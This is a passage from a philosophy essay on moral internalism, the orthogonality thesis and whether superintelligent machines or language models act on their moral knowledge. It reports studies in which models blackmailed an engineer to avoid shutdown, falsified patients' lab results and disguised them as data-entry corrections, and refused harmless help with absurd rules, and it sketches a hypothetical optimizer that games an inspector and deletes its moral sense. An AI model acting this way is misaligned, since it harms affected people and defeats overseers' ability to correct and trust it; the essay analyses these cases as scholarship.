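He thinks the optimistic argument mistakes a claim about what counts as a moral judgment for a prediction about what intelligence will cause. A bachelor is unmarried by definition, but the definition doesn't prevent a man from marrying. Similarly, internalism implies that we shouldn't call the machine's state a moral judgment, but this doesn't change the state.

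If externalism is true, a superintelligence might judge that it ought to spare us and not care. Internalism rules this out, but only because it implies that a machine that doesn't care hasn't made the judgment. The machine could kill us in either case, so the distinction makes no practical difference to us.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes a standard that leads to a similar result. By this standard, an AI system has an ethics of its own only if it can work out moral principles for itself, intends to do what is right by those principles, and can revise them when it finds inconsistencies. The paperclip machine fails because it lacks that intention, however well it reasons. This seems a sensible way to use the phrase "its own ethics", but it gives us no reason to expect intelligent machines to meet the standard.

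If knowing that you ought to do something includes judging that you ought to, the first four steps do entail the fifth, so anyone who rejects the conclusion, including Dung, has to reject one of those four. Dung accepts internalism for the sake of argument, and his reply doesn't depend on denying that there are moral truths. It casts doubt on the third step, because a machine that never judges that it ought to spare us doesn't know that it ought to.

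### What would the machine not know?

An optimist can object that such a machine would be ignorant of something very important, so it wouldn't be superintelligent. To test this objection, suppose the machine is about to turn the people of a town into paperclips. It knows how much each of them will suffer and what they would have done with their lives. It knows what every moral philosopher has written and can predict what they would conclude after another thousand years of discussion. According to the internalist, it still doesn't know that it ought to leave the town alone.

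If the machine didn't know calculus, it would design faulty factories. But it is hard to find anything it would do badly for lack of moral knowledge, because its plans depend on how steel behaves and how people will react, and it fully understands both.

Whether the optimist's objection works therefore depends on what "intelligence" means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning, and choosing means to ends. He says that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could have this skill to the highest degree and still lack another faculty needed to understand those facts. If he is right, the third step doesn't follow from the first two.

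We could instead define a superintelligence as a mind that grasps all truths, including moral ones. The third step would then be true by definition, and internalism would guarantee that every superintelligence has some moral motivation. But the paperclip machine would no longer count as a superintelligence, and it would be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that a machine that can build a shell around a star to capture its energy keeps that power even if we define "intelligent" or "truly understands" to exclude it.

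In *bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), John Danaher describes an objection to Bostrom on which some true beliefs necessarily motivate, and agents acquire more true beliefs as they become more intelligent. This leaves a gap, because an agent can keep acquiring true beliefs without acquiring the ones that motivate. There are infinitely many truths about arithmetic alone that it could learn instead.

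The optimist needs some connection between moral knowledge and the skills that make a machine powerful. Perhaps the machine needs moral knowledge to predict people, who would resist being turned into paperclips and who often act on their moral views. If those views partly reflect moral truths, the machine might have to learn those truths too, and they would then motivate it.

This is a better argument than insisting that intelligent beings know everything, but the machine only needs to predict what people *think* is right. Williams's observer can predict what villagers will call unchaste without sharing their values. If McDowell is correct that outsiders can't reliably apply words like "cruel" to new cases, the machine might make some mistakes about us, and they could be serious. It could reduce them by watching what we do. It might also pursue its goal in ways that nobody would notice until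 it was too late, or become so powerful that our reactions made no difference.

### How strong would the motivation be?

Suppose the argument works, and the superintelligence has some motivation to do what is right. Simple internalism doesn't imply anything about how strong that motivation is. Earth weighs about 6 trillion trillion kilograms, enough for 6,000 trillion trillion one-gram paperclips if a machine could use all of it. Suppose the machine cares about people enough to give up a trillion paperclips to save one life. There are about 8 billion of us, so it would give up 8 billion trillion paperclips to save everyone. It would gain 750,000 times as many by destroying the planet.

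Bostrom makes the same point without the arithmetic. He says an agent with a strong enough standing desire could pursue almost anything, even if some beliefs can motivate on their own. The optimist can rule this out only with Häggström's stronger premise that moral knowledge overrides every other motive, which few philosophers now accept.

A weak moral motive might still save us if the machine had to give up very little to spare us. If it could get nearly as much material from uninhabited planets, a slight concern for people might be enough to make it leave Earth alone. But internalism sets no minimum for how strong the concern must be, so we can't use it to predict whether this would happen.

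Most internalists also accept only a conditional version of their view, which protects us only if the machine meets the condition. If the condition is psychological normality, it isn't clear what would count as normal for a machine. If it is practical rationality, as Smith thinks, the machine might fail to meet it and still be good at making paperclips. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. This man may be irrational, but he isn't necessarily unintelligent. He would be bad at minimising his lifetime suffering, because he would choose any amount of it on a future Tuesday, but he could still be very good at other tasks, such as building a factory.

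Smith could answer that a superintelligence would probably have coherent desires, and that coherence is most of what he means by rationality. But a coherent machine would care about morality only if all fully rational agents would want the same things, and Street's coherent Caligula gives reason to doubt that they would. Communal internalists give even less reason to expect a superintelligence to act morally, since on their view a machine living among us could make genuine moral judgments and be completely unmoved by them.

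Even if the argument succeeds, a superintelligence with overriding moral motivation might not be safe for humans, unless morality gives special protection to people who already exist. Häggström discusses a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) about what would happen if pleasure were the only thing worth producing. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to rearrange all matter, including us, into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently.

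### Having a reason and being moved

Dung begins with a definition from the Stanford Encyclopedia, according to which someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something "has a reason or is motivated" to do it. This definition does not imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it judges it ought to do, because merely having a reason would satisfy the definition. Dung avoids this problem by concentrating on motivation.

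The argument comes out differently depending on which view people have in mind when they say "internalism":

| View | What it claims | What follows if the machine ought to spare us |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational internalism | Moral judgment brings some motivation | It has some motivation to spare us, if it judges that it ought to |
| Moral rationalism | A moral obligation gives the agent a reason | It has a reason to spare us, which may never move it |
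| Reasons internalism | An agent has a reason only if sound deliberation from its present motives could move it | Nothing, unless we also know that it has a reason |

Moral rationalism and reasons internalism together support a new argument for optimism. If a superintelligence ought to spare us, it has a reason to. If it has a reason to, sound deliberation from its present motives could move it to spare us. Since a superintelligence deliberates extremely well, we might expect it to do so. Dung's reply doesn't apply here because none of the argument's premises are about moral judgments.

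The argument works just as well in reverse. If a machine wants only paperclips, deliberation seemingly can't give it a motive to spare us, except where sparing us would produce more paperclips. In that case, the machine has no reason to spare us and, if moral rationalism is true, no obligation to either. Optimists therefore need independent grounds for thinking that deliberation would lead a machine to morality whatever it wanted at the start. Korsgaard's Kantian principle would provide those grounds if she could show that every rational agent must accept it.

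People who write about AI sometimes go from claims about reasons to claims about motivation without noticing. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* considers the objection that moral facts wouldn't motivate a machine that had no prior desire to prevent suffering. It replies that ignoring pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. That may well show that everyone has a *reason* to care about future Tuesdays, but the objection was about what would *motivate* the machine. The paper can connect the two by defining a fully rational agent as one that acts on its reasons. It would then have to show that a superintelligence would be rational in this sense as well as good at planning.

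*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) contains a different confusion. It describes moral insight without moral motivation as "weakness of the will" and asks whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be possible or dangerous. But a weak-willed person does have moral motivation, and a machine without moral motivation could still have every other kind. The worrying case resembles Wallace's cynic more than a depressed person.

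### Could a superintelligence rethink its goals?

Müller and Cannon's main argument doesn't depend on internalism. They think the usual case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that a superintelligence would escape our control assumes it has general intelligence like ours, only greater. But the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a generally intelligent machine couldn't do the same.

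Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that such a machine might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Yet they don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine could realise the first two things but not the third. This is a fair challenge, because the machine becomes dangerous only by thinking about much more than Go.

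Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could consider any thought we can. But to decide whether one goal is better than another, it needs a standard of comparison, and a paperclip machine's only standard is how many paperclips each choice will produce. If it adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, it would make fewer paperclips, so it has a strong reason to keep its current goal. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". Dung compares it to wanting your football team to win. You wouldn't want to start supporting the other side, since you might then help them beat your own team.

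There are exceptions, but they don't make the machine any more moral. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine demands that the paperclip machine adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 100,000 trillion paperclips. The paperclip machine changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

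Müller and Cannon's own illustrations fit this account well. They describe a general who realises it is better to lose a battle in order to win the war. She gives up a means, but her final goal stays the same. They also mention an adult who lets a young child win at chess, but that adult already cares about more than chess. A machine with only one final goal has no other concern to act on.

Still, people do seem to change what they want for its own sake, for example when they come to care about animals. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because someone who starts to care about animals hasn't just found a new way to get food or air. His further suggestion that machines may differ from us is more convincing. In standard reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding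 them, the designers decide what to reward, and the same method can make a system good at getting almost any reward they choose.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later conceded that this defence is partly circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have such a goal and keep it, which would be impossible if moral knowledge overrode every other motive. The argument about preserving goals therefore assumes that only a machine's present goals can move it, and the kind of optimist Häggström imagines denies this.

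### Do moral learning and general learning depend on each other?

Railton has a more modest argument for optimism. According to Dung, he suggested in 2020 that agents may learn to respond to the moral and non-moral features of a situation through the same process, so that neither ability matures properly without the other. If so, moral responsiveness could be a "deep feature" of highly intelligent machines, and removing it would damage their general ability to solve problems. Railton claims only that a superintelligence might normally turn out moral, not that every possible one would.

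Dung replies that a machine could become excellent at answering moral questions without caring about the answers. This reply succeeds if Railton uses "responsive" to mean only that the machine can recognise what matters morally. But the word can also mean that the machine gives weight to it when acting. Railton would then be making a claim about motivation, and the difference between understanding and motivation wouldn't refute it. To settle it, someone would have to find out whether machines that learn to solve hard problems also tend to become morally motivated.

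Part of Railton's evidence, the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, has become less persuasive. Recent reviewers doubt that psychopaths have any general deficit in moral judgment, and the psychopaths who plan badly might do so for reasons unrelated to morality. Even if cognitive and moral deficits were firmly connected in humans, the connection might not hold in machines, which don't learn about the world by growing up among people who love and punish them.

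Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models, which learn from what people write, absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He adds that an intelligence without such values would face the "frame problem". There are too many possible actions and consequences for any computer to examine, and values help a mind concentrate on what is relevant.

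This is a good reason to think that an intelligent system needs priorities of some kind, but they needn't be moral. The director of a paperclip company, for example, ignores most facts about the world because they don't affect paperclips. Learning about human values also isn't the same as acquiring them, and whether existing models have done both is a separate empirical question.

The forum essay on the orthogonality thesis makes a bolder version of Railton's suggestion. Its author gives the thesis about a 50% chance of being true, and argues that a machine that could reason its way to the truths of mathematics would also discover that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. A paperclip machine may be easy to imagine, but we can also imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, and we don't expect a real superintelligence to be a creationist.

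The analogy does show that imagining a machine tells us little about what training will produce. But a creationist machine would make bad predictions about bacteria, and one ignorant of mathematics would build bad rockets. Training on practical tasks would tend to correct these mistakes. It would correct a moral mistake only if the mistake also made the machine worse at its tasks, or if its trainers rewarded good moral answers. Even then, the machine might give good answers without caring about them. One reader similarly objects in the comments that designers could build a machine to discover true norms and forget to make it follow them.

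In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong sets moral realism aside because philosophers disagree about it and can't settle it by experiment. He asks instead what kinds of machine could exist. One of his examples is a supercomputer that predicts the consequences of actions and advises an obedient agent with some measurable goal. This arrangement doesn't seem to restrict what the goal could be.

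He then lists what people would have to believe if they denied that a highly efficient machine could have some ordinary goal, such as making paperclips. They would have to believe that a human society with enormous resources and a strong desire to build such a machine would still fail after trying for a million years, and even that the society couldn't pursue the goal effectively itself. Yet people work hard for all sorts of goals when someone pays them enough, and doing so doesn't make them less intelligent.

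An optimist could reply that paid workers sometimes refuse to do terrible things, so intelligence might not be available for every goal. But many intelligent people have organised atrocities, so the restriction is probably not very tight. Armstrong's argument is strong against the claim that a superintelligent amoral machine is impossible, but much weaker against Railton, because such a machine can be possible and still be an unlikely result of the way people build machines.

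In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) also hopes, without claiming a guarantee, that advanced AI systems will share our values because they have discovered the same moral truths. She calls this possibility "natural alignment". But she expects it to fail if we use those values to control the systems by force, since autonomous agents won't willingly keep norms that others use to suppress them. If moral knowledge overrode all other motives, a machine that had it would act morally however badly we had treated it. Her proposal therefore makes sense only if a machine could know what was right and decide, perhaps out of resentment or self-interest, not to do it.

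## Is an artificial optimizer an amoralist?

Sekatskaya's proposal allows for a machine that knows what is right and decides not to do it. Whether the paperclip machine could be like that depends on how it makes decisions. Suppose it is an optimizer, a system that chooses the actions it predicts will best serve a fixed goal. Its designers score it only on how many paperclips it makes, and it predicts very accurately which acts are wrong.

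### A machine that counts paperclips

The machine needs water for its factory. It could buy the water, which is permissible and would yield 60 paperclips, but it drains a village's only well, which is wrong and yields 100.

Then the government appoints an inspector. If the machine drains the well, there is a 50% chance that he will impose a fine that reduces its output by 90 paperclips. The expected loss of 45 makes draining the well worth only 55, so the machine buys its water. When the inspector retires and nobody replaces him, it starts draining the well again. With these payoffs, it leaves the well alone only if the chance of a fine is above 4/9, or about 44%.

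The machine uses the wrongness of draining the well only to predict what the inspector will do. This is clearer if the inspector has mistaken moral views. Suppose the permissible act now yields 100 paperclips and the wrongful act 60, but the inspector condemns the permissible act and fines the machine for it instead.

| Situation | Value of wrongful act | Value of permissible act | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
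| No inspector | 100 | 60 | Wrongful |
| 50% chance of a 90-clip fine for the wrongful act | 55 | 60 | Permissible |
| Inspector retires | 100 | 60 | Wrongful |
| Payoffs swapped, inspector fines the permissible act | 60 | 55 | Wrongful |

In the last row, the machine does wrong because the inspector is wrong about morality.

The machine makes 60 paperclips while he is there and 100 when he isn't, so it would also give up as many as 40 to have him removed. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make us stop caring about babies, and asks why a self-improving machine wouldn't take a digital version by deleting its moral sense. Someone who loves babies would refuse the pill because she can foresee what she might do to them after taking it. A machine that cared about the villagers for their own sake would keep that concern for the same reason. But the paperclip machine has no such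 concern, so it would delete any part of itself that made it leave the well alone.

### Why it looks like an amoralist

We can always wonder whether a human candidate has hidden motives. Patrick, for example, may have a tendency to help that is too weak to show. But we have specified how the machine chooses, so it can't have a hidden motive. If both acts yielded 60 paperclips, it would have no preference between them, whereas even the faintest moral motive would break the tie. Eggers devised this kind of test for M, who had to choose between an honest world and a dishonest one.

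The machine isn't depressed, since it makes paperclips tirelessly, and it isn't weak-willed, since it never had any inclination to spare the village. It is even hard to call it irrational, because its beliefs are accurate, its plans work, and it has no second goal to conflict with its first. If it judged that draining the well was wrong, it would be a counterexample to simple internalism. Smith's conditional version would still hold only if every fully rational agent would want to spare the village.

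Nobody has built this machine, but a merely possible case would be enough if the machine in it made a moral judgment. A machine that predicts which acts are wrong may not be making a moral judgment.

### Prediction and judgment

To avoid the fine, the machine needs to know that the inspector thinks it is wrong to drain a village's only well, but it doesn't need a view about whether he is right. So Hare's reply, that amoralists only report what other people call wrong, fits the machine much better than it fits Vera, who disagrees with her whole town. Internalists and externalists should both conclude that the machine, as described so far, isn't an amoralist, because a belief about an inspector's opinions isn't a moral judgment, whether or not it motivates anyone.

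Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, distinguish two things that engineers might try to build. One is a "moral microscope", which would detect moral facts that people miss, if there are any. The other is a simulation of how people form moral judgments, including their limitations, much like a computer model of the weather. A machine running such a simulation could predict that people would condemn an act without condemning it itself.

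According to Frank and Klincewicz, internalism makes it far harder to build a machine that really makes moral judgments. Engineers would have to give the machine motivation as well as the ability to tell right from wrong, and it is unclear what would count as motivation in a machine. They note that externalism is easier to implement, but admit that this doesn't make it true.

Giving an optimizer a motive may be easier than giving it a moral opinion, though. Engineers could deduct 50 paperclips from its score whenever it does something that it predicts people would call wrong. Draining the well would then be worth 50, and the machine would buy its water even with no inspector. It still wouldn't seem to have a moral opinion. Engineers could use the same method to make it avoid acts that people call funny, and that wouldn't give it a sense of humour. Internalists can agree, because they think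 motivation is necessary for moral judgment, not sufficient.

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks suggests that people who make moral judgments can step back from any aim and ask whether it is good. A machine that maximizes a fixed score lacks this "reflective distance", and so does one that has only learned to predict human verdicts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn by observing them. Sparks objects that even if such a machine became certain of our preferences, it should still be able to ask whether satisfying them was right. Most people now accept horrific treatment of animals, for example.

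Sparks also says that the answers to such questions matter to what we do, which comes close to assuming internalism. But someone can ask such a question without caring about the answer. Patrick can ask whether his career matters more than the people he could help, conclude that it doesn't, and carry on as before. An externalist can therefore accept that moral judgment requires reflective distance without accepting that it requires motivation.

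Lu looks for evidence in what a machine contributes. When the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people attributed its success to brute-force search and rules supplied by its designers. AlphaGo, by contrast, found moves that professional Go players began to study. Lu thinks a machine could similarly show that it had moral views of its own, if it responded to new cases in ways that its designers hadn't supplied and people could learn from. (Lu's requirement of an intention to do what is right can't help us here, since any unmoved agent would fail it.)

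Vera's town offers a test of this kind. A machine that only forecasts verdicts would report that inherited debt is fair, because everyone there says so. A machine that argued against the practice, as Vera does, would be doing more than forecasting current verdicts, but it might still be forecasting what the townspeople would say after more reflection. So we should also find out what changes its judgment. Suppose the townspeople accept the practice because they believe the repayments fund schools, but the machine learns that the lenders keep the money and that nobody else will ever find out. The machine would then have a reason to think worse of the practice, but no reason to change its forecast of what the townspeople will say.

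A machine that predicted the verdicts of perfectly informed and impartial critics would pass this test too. But internalists who attributed this kind of belief to Vera found it hard to distinguish from a moral judgment. Frank and Klincewicz also point out that we can check the moral microscope's findings only against our own considered views, so we might mistake an insight for a malfunction.

If a machine passed such tests and still drained the well, it would be at least as good a candidate for amoralism as Vera.

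### How well do language models reason about ethics?

Language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are better candidates for making moral judgments, because they can both predict verdicts and argue about moral questions. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested whether models could identify what matters morally in a case, weigh it, connect it to reasons, reach a coherent judgment, and notice when they needed more information.

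In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes this and later work by his research group. In the first study, human judges compared answers to 12 cases without knowing who had written them, and rated the models' answers at least as highly as people's. The models did worse when the researchers padded the cases with irrelevant detail. In a later study of 1,000 cases, irrelevant detail made little difference to which features the models identified.

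Another team had philosophers write detailed marking criteria for moral dilemmas, and the best models' answers earned only 60–70% of the marks. Lazar's group then had models write the criteria themselves, and the models scored up to 89%. Lazar thinks current models probably reason about morality better than the median human, at least when someone has already described the situation in a short text.

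The models do less well when they have to recognise that a rule doesn't deserve obedience. Lazar's group asked them to help people get round unjust or absurd rules in cases where helping would harm nobody. The GPT models refused almost as often as they did when refusal was justified, while Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of case. The refusals are only weak evidence that some models merely repeat what authorities approve of. Lazar attributes them to the models' training, not to a lack of ability, and a model could recognise that a rule is absurd and still refuse to help someone evade it.

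### Do models act on their moral judgments?

Lazar distinguishes knowing which action the reasons support from being disposed to take it, and most of his group's tests concern the first. Other researchers have compared models' stated values with the actions they choose. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that the stated values of six models poorly predicted their actions. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which used 4,941 scenarios, found that the gap persisted even when models reasoned explicitly before writing dialogue.

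These gaps concern values in general. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested conduct that is more clearly wrong. They tested models as agents in 40 simulated workplaces, and later updated the results with newer models. Each agent had ethical or legal rules to follow and a target it couldn't honestly meet. In one workplace, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. One model rewrote the lab results of the other 25 patients and described the changes as corrections to data entry errors.

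A panel of models scored how serious each violation was. The researchers then checked whether the model that had committed a violation would call it unethical when asked to judge it. The table shows six of the 12 models.

| Model | Runs with an intentional violation | Share of those runs the model later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | None to judge |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 82.4% |
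| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 93.9% |

Across all the models, this adds up to 247 of 298 violations, or 83%.

The models gave these verdicts afterwards, when asked to review a record for misconduct, so what looks like amoralism may not be. A man who shouts at his daughter and condemns himself for it that evening isn't an amoralist, and he may not have been thinking about right and wrong while he was shouting. The results show that the models could recognise the violations, but not that they judged their acts wrong at the time or that they had no motivation to refrain.

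In Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment", researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) quote the reasoning of a model that has learned that an employee called Kyle is having an affair. It first writes that using this information is "an ethical gray area" and could be considered blackmail. It then decides to blackmail him anyway, because its main goal is to serve American interests, it can't do that if Kyle decommissions it, and "the stakes are high".

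This falls short of amoralism in two ways. Calling something a grey area isn't quite judging it wrong. And if we take the reasoning at face value, the model gives the ethical problem some weight, though less than its goal, whereas an amoralist would give it none.

The model may also have been playing a part. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in fiction. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the model's reasoning describes a character's thoughts, much as a novelist can write a murderer's thoughts without sharing them.

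### Can training supply moral motivation?

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to train the misbehaviour away. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

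A different set of examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked at least as well with far less text. The model was never tempted in these examples, but practice in reasoning well about other people's choices improved its own choices when it was tempted. In this respect, it resembles Smith's good and strong-willed person, whose motivation follows her moral judgment.

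Claude Sonnet 4 had also drafted and revised the advice, guided by instructions and extracts from Anthropic's written principles. So it could produce good moral advice before the training made it behave better. An externalist will say that it already made moral judgments and the training added the motivation. An internalist can answer that it was only writing what its instructions called for, and that the training gave it its first moral judgments. The experiment is compatible with both views, but the internalist needs a reason other than the model's earlier behaviour to deny that the advice expressed moral judgments.

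Another result gives the internalist a little support. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's principles and found that the models answered "What does Claude think?" differently from "What do you think?" The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. So a model can report the values of a character called Claude without fully adopting them, which is close to using moral words in inverted commas.

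Whether the training produced anything like moral motivation depends partly on how we define it. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of language models' abilities, defines "moral motivation" as consistency between a model's stated moral principles and its outputs. That definition is too broad, because a paperclip machine that said draining wells was wrong would count as morally motivated even if it refrained from draining them only because of the inspector.

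Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, adopt a stricter standard from John Rawls, on which an agent must act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. They argue that a machine without feelings could in principle have the capacities this requires, such as understanding the principles and applying them to particular cases, though they don't think current systems do.

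The Anthropic experiments provide some evidence about which kind of disposition a model has. Training on temptations like those in the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations, so it seems to have learned to avoid particular acts. The advice examples improved conduct in situations unlike the training, as we would expect if a model had acquired a more general concern. But Anthropic tested its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

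### Does written reasoning reveal a judgment?

Much of this evidence consists of what models write about their own choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "facsimile problem", Julia Haas and colleagues' term for the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Most evaluations don't address this problem. A review of published tests, cited in *Position* (2026), found that tests examining models' justifications typically don't check whether the reasoning supports the decision.

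We could test whether a model's stated reasons explain its behavior by changing the facts it cites. If it refuses to contact a patient and cites her lack of consent, we can run the case again with her consent. If it still refuses and gives another reason, the first reason probably wasn't why it refused. But people also make up reasons after the fact, and we don't conclude that they make no moral judgments.

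Looking inside the model may help, but it hasn't been enough so far. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), researchers can trace some causes within smaller models but can't confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic has a method for converting a model's internal numbers into readable text, which could reveal thoughts that the model doesn't write down. But if the text included "this is wrong", we would still have to ask whether the model was judging the act or predicting what people would say about it.

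### Are language models optimizers?

Dung suggests that if a system trained by reinforcement learning has goals at all, the reward seems to determine its final goal, which is a reason to think that some trained systems have fixed goals. Some game-playing programs, for example, learn to move in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, after training them to predict text. But Dung notes that it is unclear what goals, if any, other kinds of training produce.

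Language models don't behave much like the paperclip machine. Li and colleagues compared two nearly identical tasks in which an agent had to check experimental data against statistical thresholds and write a report. Models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. An agent that cared only about meeting the thresholds would have cheated about equally often in both.

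The wording of the instructions also had inconsistent effects. In each scenario, one version of the instructions required the model to reach the target, and the other only described the benefits of reaching it. In 50 pairs of runs, a model cheated only when the target was required, but in 30 pairs it cheated only when the target was not required.

Lazar's group tested whether models' preferences are coherent. They took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing, then had models choose between these and other statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose each better version at least as often as the one before it. The best models scored between 70% and 80%. An optimizer that ranked everything by the number of paperclips it produced would pass easily.

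So today's language models are not much like the paperclip machine, although more training that rewards results could make future agents more like it. Lazar hopes that greater coherence will bring models' conduct into line with their moral knowledge. It may, but coherence alone is not enough, since the paperclip machine is perfectly coherent and still drains the well.

### Is AI like a psychopath?

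Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, examines the comparison of AI agents to psychopaths, which is popular in the news. She notes that both lack moral emotions and can choose effective means to their ends. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) adds that both can display empathy without feeling it.

The comparison is a useful warning against trusting kind words. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, published in 2024, reports that people rated a language model's moral explanations better than those written by humans. They also rated the model highly for intelligence but not for compassion, which reminded the researchers of the saying that psychopaths "know the words but not the music". These ratings measure how the model came across to readers, but they don't show what would move it to act.

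Comparing the paperclip machine to a psychopath is misleading. Diagnosed psychopaths often plan badly, whereas the machine plans superbly. They also seem to make moral judgments, which the machine may not do, and may have some concern for others, which the machine lacks.

For language models, the weak step in the argument is inferring a lack of motivation from a lack of emotion. *Moral zombies* argues that algorithms can't be moral agents because they don't feel anything. Feeling may well matter for responsibility, but neither internalists nor externalists define motivation as a feeling. In humans, weak emotional responses may indicate weak concern because of how human brains work. We have no similar grounds for inferring what a machine will do from what it feels. A machine with no feelings could reliably leave the well alone, whether or not there was an inspector, if its training had made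 it give enough weight to what happens to the villagers.
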